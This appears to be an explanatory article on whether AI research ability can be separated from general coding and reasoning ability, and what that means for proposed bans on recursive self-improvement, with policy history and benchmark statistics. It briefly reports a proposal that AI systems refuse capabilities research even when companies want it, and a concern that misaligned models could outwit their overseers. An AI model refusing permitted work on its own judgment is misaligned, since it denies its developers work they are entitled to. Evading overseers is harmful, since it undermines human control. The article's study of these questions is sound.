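# Entanglement of AI research ability with general coding and reasoning ability

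## What AI research consists of and why some want to ban models that can do it

AI research ability is how well a model can do the work that produces better AI systems, from writing training code to choosing experiments. General ability is how well it does the coding, reasoning and knowledge tasks that ordinary users pay for. Entanglement is the claim that nobody can raise, cap or remove a model's research ability without affecting its general ability in much the same way.

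Some people want governments to ban models that can do AI research because they fear such models would speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. If AI research ability is entangled with general coding and reasoning ability, the ban would also halt work on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest ability reached so far. Its supporters would then be asking governments to agree to a much broader restriction.

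### How developers make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text and code through the network, much of it from the internet. At each point the network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and a training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Developers don't have to target particular skills at this stage. The training data can include recipes, court rulings, computer programs and machine-learning papers, and the network learns to continue all of them.

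The second stage trains the network on tasks. For a long time developers relied on demonstrations written by human experts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that has driven progress in mathematics and coding. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check shows which attempts succeeded, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The method suits fields where checking is quick and cheap. That excludes most of biology but includes some AI research, where a program can alter a training procedure, run it and measure the result.

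An agent is a model connected to tools by a program that runs it in a loop. The model outputs a step, such as a command to run some code, and the program executes it and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. The same weights that answer a customer's question about a spreadsheet can also drive an agent that edits training code.

### The work itself

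There is no authoritative list of what AI researchers do. The most useful breakdown is in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It starts with the two main jobs at a frontier AI company. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time.

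Six kinds of task cover most of this, and they differ in how far ordinary software work contains them too.

| Task | What it involves | Does ordinary software work include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data work | Collecting, cleaning and generating training text, problems and practice environments | Mostly. Many firms build data pipelines and test environments; judging what will teach a model is special to AI |
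| Training code | Writing and debugging the programs that train a model across many chips | Yes. It is large-scale programming |
| Chip-level code | Rewriting the innermost routines so that processors waste less time | Yes, as a specialism, for instance in games and scientific simulation |
| Running experiments | Launching runs, catching failures, keeping records | Yes. It resembles operating any large online service |
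| Reading results | Deciding whether a gain is real and why it appeared | Partly. Debugging and performance analysis call for similar reasoning |
| Choosing the next question | Forming hypotheses, ranking ideas, dividing up computing time | Rarely. The nearest relatives are other sciences and product strategy |

The rows overlap. Toner and colleagues assign the analysis of results to engineers in one passage and the interpretation of unexpected results to scientists in another. They also rank the work by difficulty, from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing ideas and finally strategy, but they concede that these levels overlap, since designing a new software system can be harder than running a simple experiment.

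Still, there is a real break near the bottom of the table. IFP, a think tank in Washington, observes that models of research automation usually assume two ingredients, software engineering and research taste. Research taste is skill in choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and in judging the results. A small trial suggests that a model can have much of the engineering skill without the taste. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave an agent the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors grade its work as they would a conference submission. The agent solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of its papers, citing poorly motivated experiments and no novel contribution. Two projects and one model are thin evidence, but the pattern matters for a ban because the tasks the agent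 did well are largely ones that ordinary programmers also do.

### The feared feedback loop

AI companies already hand much of their coding to their own models, and many researchers worry about the point at which the models can do the rest of the work. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. If this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, compressed years of advances into months or less, the result would be what they call an intelligence explosion. Society would have less time to prepare defences, and the people who might catch a dangerous fault would be less and less involved in the work.

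Whether the loop accelerates or dies away depends on a contest between a growing workforce and ideas that become harder to find. Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software and $E$ for research labour. Chan and colleagues model progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ captures how much extra labour helps and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder. Once AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality. The percentage growth rate of $A$ then varies as $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress speeds up if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1 and fades if it falls short. Historical data from three subfields of AI, which Ho and Whitfill analysed in 2025, give central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. With a first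 doubling of four and a half months, progress would run at ten times today's pace after roughly a year and a half.

That forecast is less certain than it looks. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval for $r$ extends below 1, where diminishing returns dominate. The data also come from years when compute, the amount of calculation available to researchers, was growing fast. Some of the gains attributed to ideas may have come from more compute, which Chan and colleagues say would bias $r$ upward. Other omissions, such as gains from later-stage training, could bias it downward.

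A shortage of compute could also stop the loop more directly, because new ideas need testing. If the tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software advances alone cannot produce an explosion. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, but that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set one off.

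Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop between people who expected rapid acceleration and those who expected a plateau. They doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away the other's data. Participants broadly agreed, however, that explosion scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now.

### From a request for tools to calls for limits

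On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered over 1,300 signatures by IFP's count. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

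Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately or propose a ban. IFP found empirical support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but judged that the case for grave danger, and for pacing as the remedy, rests more on qualitative argument. It also called the word "pacing" vague. Its own version would set thresholds for particular research activities, and a company that crossed one would face incentives to move staff and compute to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely.

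By September, public statements used stronger language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that month, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Two days later, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, published an open letter. He welcomed Amodei's proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

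Civil-society groups then called for limits on recursive self-improvement. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. The statement objects that companies today set, measure and judge their own limits, and it calls for a common threshold that outsiders can verify. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called on countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until the research to make it safe exists. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. He attributed the same demand to Türk, and asked for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both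 China and the United States.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026) accuses Anthropic of pursuing recursive self-improvement even though its own executives warn about it. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants the company to stop and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

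These texts agree on the danger but don't fully specify what the rule should apply to. Recursive self-improvement is a process, but a law has to apply to something an inspector can find. There are at least three candidates.

### What a rule could limit

A capability ban forbids making or holding a model that can do certain things. Some proposed agreements would apply such a ban to research ability. An inspector would test the model, and if it did too well at AI research, its developer could not keep it, whatever the intended use. Such a ban is attractive because nobody can misuse, leak or steal a model that does not exist. Chan and colleagues include a milder measure among their options for policymakers, which would limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period without capping the level they eventually reach.

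A use restriction allows the model but forbids applying it to certain work. Examples include IFP's thresholds on research activities and the power to pause specific research workloads in a data centre, which Chan and colleagues suggest preparing. Customers could keep using their coding assistant, but the developer could not use it to develop its successor. Violations would be hard to detect. Companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate a great deal of research before any outsider noticed. Even an inspector with access would see agents writing and debugging code, as they also do in permitted software work.

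A compute cap limits the amount of calculation that a developer may use to train or run a model. It is easier to check because it concerns chips and electricity and requires no judgement about what the calculation is for. However, this also means that a cap on training compute restricts a medical model as much as a model for AI research. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as software improves. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. At that rate, after a year the cap would allow a model that would have needed about six times as much compute when the cap began.

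Entanglement matters most for the capability ban. A use restriction can leave a very capable model on the market, and a compute cap applies regardless of a model's mix of skills. But a ban on research ability spares the rest of the industry only if developers can build a model that is excellent at programming for customers and poor at improving AI. Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about how closely such abilities are linked. Some found it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things, while Toner and colleagues report that others expected it to stay narrow without costly new data for each field. A ban raises the converse question of whether developers can keep research ability below a legal limit while still building frontier models.

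## The argument that the two abilities cannot be separated

Critics of a capability ban reason in five steps:

1. AI research consists mostly of coding, reasoning and judgement.
2. Customers who pay for frontier models want the same skills.
3. Training that improves these skills for customers also improves them for research.
4. Any model good enough to sell at the frontier will therefore exceed any research limit low enough to matter.
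5. So a ban on models above the limit stops frontier development.

Chan and colleagues trace the idea of machines designing better successors to Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1966. Good, a mathematician, observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would surpass them at that one too. His argument applies only to a machine that is better at everything. The objection to a ban depends on a stronger claim, that a model which excels at commercial work will also be good at AI research.

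*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) contains a clear version of the stronger claim. The paper is based on interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from frontier AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. One scientist at a frontier company said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D", though it might need a little more work. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path from coding help to autonomous research. The interviews show what informed people expected, but the sample was small and not random, and the study did not test any model.

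The opposite view had appeared by May 2024 in the post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. Its author worried that a model with bad aims could outwit its overseers if it knew how they trained and tested it, and proposed leaving machine-learning papers out of the training data. The author thought this might bring large safety gains at "almost no general capability cost", but also gave the counterargument that training on code seems to help general reasoning and research papers might help in the same way.

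### Testing the steps

A job can share nearly all its skills with other work and still depend on one that the other work doesn't require. Conference interpreters and literary translators both need two languages, but an excellent translator may be useless as an interpreter because she has never learned to listen and speak at once. Research could likewise depend on a further skill, even though it is fair to describe it as mostly coding, reasoning and judgement by hours worked.

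AI research might require research taste in addition to general coding and reasoning ability. Fifteen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two interviewees said the difficulty was validation, because a model can produce many ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

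Another candidate is the know-how that engineers pick up from large training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, such a run can take three months or more, and engineers may learn little from small experiments about what works at that scale. Companies also publish little of what they learn, and IFP complains that outsiders poorly understand how scaling up one of the main recent training methods affects progress. A model trained on public text would miss much of this know-how, although a developer could fill the gap with its internal records.

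Endurance on long projects is a weaker candidate for a skill specific to AI research, because any customer who wants an agent to rebuild a large piece of software needs it too.

Shared ingredients therefore don't prove that a good commercial model will be a good researcher. What matters is whether general ability can make up for the missing ingredient. Let $G$ stand for general ability, $S$ for the special ingredient and $R$ for research ability, and consider two extremes:

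$$R = G + S \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \min(G, S)$$

If the ingredients add together, $R$ will rise with $G$ until the model exceeds the limit, even if a developer holds $S$ at zero. If the scarcer ingredient determines $R$, a model with poor taste stays a poor researcher however well it codes. Real research probably lies in between. A model with mediocre judgement can compensate by trying many more experiments when each one takes little time and compute and is easy to score, but not when each test is a three-month training run.

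People can also supply the research taste that a model lacks. Suppose engineering takes up a share $p$ of the time on a research project, and a model cuts that time to almost nothing while humans do the rest at their usual pace. The project then runs about $1/(1-p)$ times as fast. If $p$ were 80 percent, a model with no research taste would speed up the work about fivefold. A government that fears faster AI progress would have reason to consider such a model dangerous, so the critics' argument can hold even if research taste proves hard to automate.

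The step about customers is only partly true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people commonly ask chat systems for simple facts, summaries and ideas, and that tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence. Many users could therefore already manage with a cheaper model and would lose little if frontier development stopped. Customers who pay extra for frontier models presumably have harder problems, such as large software projects, and their needs are closest to a researcher's, so the step holds for them.

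Experiments are needed to show whether training a model for customers also improves its research ability. Computer security offers a suggestive parallel. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an evaluation published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level security tasks, close to the 68.6 percent of Anthropic's Mythos. The institute suggested that skill at attacking computer systems may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. That is possible, but two similar scores can't rule out that both companies trained for the skill.

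The amount of spillover also matters. If a large gain in general ability brings only a small gain in research ability, developers can improve their products for a long time before they reach the limit. The critics' argument doesn't require that training on research improve everything else.

### Where the limit sits

Even if training one ability also improves the other, whether a limit would halt frontier development depends on where governments set it relative to models already on sale. A limit below those models would outlaw existing products, and the critics would plainly be right that development would halt. Developers could continue under a higher limit until their models reached it.

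Models do seem able to improve somewhat beyond today's level before setting off an intelligence explosion, since automation has not yet raised productivity enough to cause one. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise assumes that existing systems are not yet dangerous enough to forbid. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of more capable AI.

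However, nobody knows how wide the gap is, and a cautious government would want to leave a safety margin. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to help develop a directly harmful system, even if the original could not do so. A limit that allowed for such modification would fall well below the level at which a model can automate research unaided, and perhaps close to the level of models now on sale.

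A limit can also be too low. One frontier-company scientist told Field and colleagues that a near-term threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once models passed it, in which case a ban would have needlessly stopped useful progress. A forecaster in the same study said more generally that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it tracks the abstract danger of an explosion. When critics refer to a limit "low enough to matter", they assume that someone can identify that level.

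The critics' conclusion therefore needs a qualification. If improving general ability also improves research ability, a ban stops the development of frontier models only once they reach a certain level, which could happen on the day the ban takes effect or several years later.

### What models below the limit could still do

Even if a ban stopped frontier development, it might not stop automated research. An inspector tests a model, but the research comes from a larger system that includes many copies of the model, the software that directs them and the compute they run on.

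Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run enough copies of an expert-level system to equal at least millions of top human researchers, if such systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Each copy of a model below the limit would do worse work, but if the model cost about as much to run, its owner could use just as many copies.

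Repetition can make up for low reliability. Suppose a model solves a certain research problem in 2 percent of its attempts, which would look like failure in most tests. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

For 100 attempts that is about 87 percent. The calculation suits problems such as making training code run faster, where a program can measure the result, but not choosing a research question, which no program can score, or problems that every copy fails to solve for the same reason. Chan and colleagues also warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.

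Better tools can also change the result. Goemans (2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from outside the underlying model, such as more compute for each problem, better surrounding software, and access to restricted assets like biological data. In AI research, a company's records of past training runs might be a similar asset. Goemans argues that rules aimed at models become less effective as more progress comes from these gains.

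*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a computer security test in which AI scored zero out of nine on one target when it worked autonomously, and nine out of nine with the help of a framework that had taken months to design. The paper accepts that results from a single planted target don't generalise. It also considers the objection that few attackers have the expertise to build such a framework. That objection is weaker for AI research, because the companies that a ban would restrain employ the people who could build one.

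An inspector could respond by testing each model with good tools and a large compute budget. This would catch more of the dangerous systems, but it would also lower the general ability a developer could legally reach, strengthening the critics' original objection.

### Three replies from supporters of a ban

Supporters can accept that frontier development must stop. Barnett's plan would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. Companies could keep running existing models and training small models or models for narrow, safe purposes. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence in a similar way, potentially for decades.

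Barnett sees entanglement as only one reason to stop training. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few, so controlling its use would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. A government also could not easily prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. In Barnett's view, it is far easier never to train the model.

This reply has a political drawback. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports the option of restraint but thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime that makes no room for harmless applications. Carlsmith also explains why halting large training runs would not be enough. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Barnett cites estimates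 of yearly improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold, and at the sixtyfold rate the rogue project would catch up in about seven months. Governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

Supporters can instead argue that the two abilities can be separated. In a note for Forethought, a research organisation, William MacAskill argues for limiting AI that can automate AI research and says that companies "could still make major profits" from other AI. He gives no figures for this and concedes that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training. One reader doubted that anyone could clearly define where the prohibited ability begins.

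There are some technical reasons to hope that the two abilities can be separated. The Singapore document describes many techniques for limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence, though they are intended for safety-critical functions rather than products that must compete at the frontier. Anthropic has experimented with putting dangerous knowledge into removable compartments of a model, but calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its products. Carlsmith agrees that capability is not a single quantity and that there may be many useful kinds of narrower or less autonomous AI, but expects the trade-offs to "bite harder" than advocates of such systems tend to hope.

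The remaining reply is to regulate how models are used, and the effects of those uses, rather than what models can do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for rules because one model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and help programmers. These uses have little in common beyond the model's technical properties, such as size and compute, which are poor proxies for harm. Regulating uses works best where a regulator already oversees them, as in hiring or lending. AI research has no such regulator, and much of it takes place inside the company that owns the model.

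IFP's thresholds on research activities belong to this group. So does the scheme in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), under which companies would stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. The paper does not specify which research to prohibit, so someone would still have to distinguish work that improves AI from ordinary software work.

*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* expresses the hope that models will turn down such work even when they are able to do it. It acknowledges that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until a model complied. A government could hardly rely on such refusals unless it also controlled how companies train their models.

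### Four claims under one word

How a government can respond to the argument depends partly on what "entanglement" means. People use the word for four different claims, and each would take different evidence to refute.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Scores on general and research tests rise together across models | Many models with similar general scores differ widely in their research scores |
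| Training one ability raises the other | Of two identical models, one receives extra training on customers' tasks and improves at them, but does no better than the other at research |
| Removing one ability damages the other | A model loses its research ability, keeps its general scores, and needs as much retraining to recover as a model that never had the ability |
| The two uses look alike to an observer | Inspectors reliably tell AI research from other software work, even when a developer tries to disguise it |

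Scores on the two abilities could rise together even if training one doesn't improve the other. A child's height and vocabulary both grow with age, but teaching a child words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, a company with more money may pay for more training in every skill at once. Governments could still learn from a correlation what the industry tends to produce now, but not what developers could produce if the law gave them a reason to try separating the two abilities.

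Spillover in training does not show that removing research ability must damage general ability. A developer might improve a model's coding, find that its research had improved too, and then delete knowledge that only researchers need. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines a version of this problem, which is whether developers can make systems that are strong but narrow. A test of removal has to include attempts to recover the ability. If a few hours of retraining bring it back, the developer has only hidden it, and anyone who obtains the weights can restore it.

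Critics of a capability ban need both claims. If training models for customers barely improved their research ability, developers would have little to remove. If it did improve that ability, but developers could remove it cheaply and in a way that lasted, they could comply with the ban and keep selling frontier models.

Toner and colleagues report that some observers regard AI in research as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. That resemblance between the two uses would make a restriction on use harder to enforce, but it would not affect an inspector's tests of what a model can do.

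## Whether scores on different tests rise together

People call four different claims entanglement. The easiest to check is that models that do well on general tests also do well on research tests. AI companies and outside evaluators have published thousands of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Most analysts of these scores find that one dimension accounts for much of the difference between models.

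### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

Suppose five imaginary models sit three tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 40 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores move together. Take each model's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, and add up the products for all the models. Dividing by the spread of the two sets of scores gives a number between −1 and 1:

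$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

For coding and research, the numerator is 1,100 and the denominator is about 1,414, so the correlation is 0.78. It is 0.89 for coding and mathematics, and 0.79 for mathematics and research. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks and ignores how far apart their scores are. From worst to best, the order is A, B, C, D, E in coding and A, C, B, E, D in research, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8.

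Principal component analysis puts the scores from all the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, up to the number of tests. In the invented table, the first component gives the three tests nearly equal weights (0.58, 0.59 and 0.56) and accounts for 88 percent of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. A single number per model therefore nearly reproduces the table. The second component accounts for 8 percent and gives research a positive weight and the other two tests negative weights. Models B and D score high on it because they do better at research than their other scores would suggest.

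Factor analysis starts from a different assumption, that a few hidden abilities produce the scores. With one hidden ability $f$, the score on test $j$ is

$$x_j=\lambda_j f+\varepsilon_j$$

where the loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on the ability and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever is peculiar to that test. Principal components describe all the variation in the table, whereas factors describe only the variation that tests share. In the example, one factor explains 88 percent of the variance in coding, 91 percent in mathematics and 69 percent in research.

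The remaining 31 percent for research matters most to a capability ban. It might reflect a skill that only researchers need, which a developer may be able to suppress, or it might come from luck or badly written questions, which would leave nothing to suppress. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The dominant dimension in real scores

Real benchmark tables are much larger, and many scores are missing. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance, and its weights are all positive. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a weight of 0.30. Two coding tests, Aider Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified, have weights of 0.29 and 0.23. WeirdML, in which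 models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a similar weight of 0.26. It is the closest to a research test among the heavily weighted benchmarks, though it covers only a small part of a researcher's job.

Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which may make the table look more orderly than it is.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an even more dominant dimension with fewer tests. In a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Such percentages are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of tests. With four tests, the first component must account for at least a quarter of the variance even if the tests are uncorrelated, while with forty tests the minimum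 is one fortieth.

Epoch AI measured this more directly by calculating rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

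However, there was no category for AI research, and five shared models is so few that their rankings would have to be identical or exactly reversed to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The medians are more stable than the result for any one pair, but they summarize a small and uneven set of results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the correlations are high, Epoch combines benchmarks into one measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number a complete table would hold. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

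$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, so two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never took the same test.

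Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully capture a model's abilities, but their ratings predict time horizons surprisingly well. METR, an independent evaluator, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a set success rate, measured by how long people need for the task. After fitting the relationship on about 60 percent of the models, Ho and colleagues could explain 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average. The broad mixture of tests behind the ratings was thus a better guide to long tasks than a dedicated software test, although few models had scores on both measures.

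The current index uses 59 benchmarks to rate 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. These now include METR's time horizons, WeirdML and PostTrainBench, in which agents train a small language model. A high correlation between one of these tests and the index is therefore partly circular, because the test helped to determine the rating.

### A second dimension that sets Claude apart

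The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives positive weights to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks. Its largest negative weights are on vision tests and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

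Later data support part of the pattern. Epoch AI rates a model in one field by keeping the benchmark difficulties from the full index and recalculating the model's ability from that field's tests alone. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics rating of 160 and a general rating of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model rated 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general rating in software engineering across most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics ratings of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ratings. For scale, Epoch AI observed when it launched the index that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

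A company's priorities can thus make its models somewhat stronger at some tasks than at others. This offers supporters of a ban only limited reassurance, because Anthropic's models are relatively strong at long software tasks, which are close to research engineering. None of these indices separates programming for customers from programming that improves AI.

### Studies that find several abilities

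*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to identify the abilities behind benchmark scores. It analysed the scores of 29 models, many from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 27 tasks, none of them in coding. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors were moderately correlated with one another. The fit was poor by the usual statistical criteria, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

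In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extracted eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tests. The factors include long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. All eight reappeared when they left out 30 percent of the models. Two models with nearly identical ratings from human users had quite different profiles across the factors.

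The same table of scores can yield both one dominant dimension and eight factors. Maimon and colleagues treat their eight factors as uncorrelated and use a method that permits rotation, which redistributes the loadings so that each factor concentrates on fewer tests. Rotation doesn't change the fit, but it can spread a general ability over several factors so that it no longer appears as a factor of its own. Maimon and colleagues also chose the number of factors partly by requiring them to cover 85 percent of the variance. Their tests are mostly language tasks, so the result provides little evidence on whether research ability can be separated from coding ability.

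*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses a more relevant division. It rates AI models and groups of people on four abilities, and it separates scientific knowledge and reasoning from the ability to carry out long tasks as an agent. The four ratings predict scores left out of the analysis better than a single rating does. However, the evidence for four abilities comes partly from the human groups, because people easily solve some abstract puzzles that most models fail. Only 6 percent of the table of test results was filled in. Without extra assumptions, such as that a company's new models tend to improve on its old ones, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

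The lab also compared ways of combining abilities, which bears on whether general ability can make up for missing research taste. Its main version adds the abilities together, so strength in one compensates for weakness in another. The estimates from a version that required every ability at once never converged. This slightly favours the additive version, though the other may have failed only because there was so little data.

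### Release date and model size

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Suppose D and E are the only recent models in the invented table. The better coder of the two is the worse researcher, yet the correlation across all five models is still 0.78, largely because A is poor at everything. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Its data include METR results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

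Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Across 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Release date therefore inflates the general dimension but doesn't account for most of it.

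Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. The share fell to 80 percent for seven models from the next six months, and to 64 percent for models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived. If that decline is real, general ability has become a poorer guide to specific abilities.

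But the last figure comes from only four models, too few to test for significance, as Krakauer acknowledges. Some of the older benchmarks had also become easy by then. When every good model scores above 90 percent, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, which weakens correlations whatever the models' real abilities. The fall on the five-benchmark set, from 92 to 77 percent between the first two of these periods, is better evidence, but each of those figures comes from only seven models.

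Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general dimension, models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed the first component, seven of ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of that negative average results from the method, because removing the first component from five tests with equal weights and equal remaining variance forces the average correlation to −0.25. The coding test still correlated positively with school arithmetic and negatively with graduate-level science. This pattern suggests that writing short programs and answering hard science questions draw on somewhat different abilities, but it doesn't prove that there is a trade-off.

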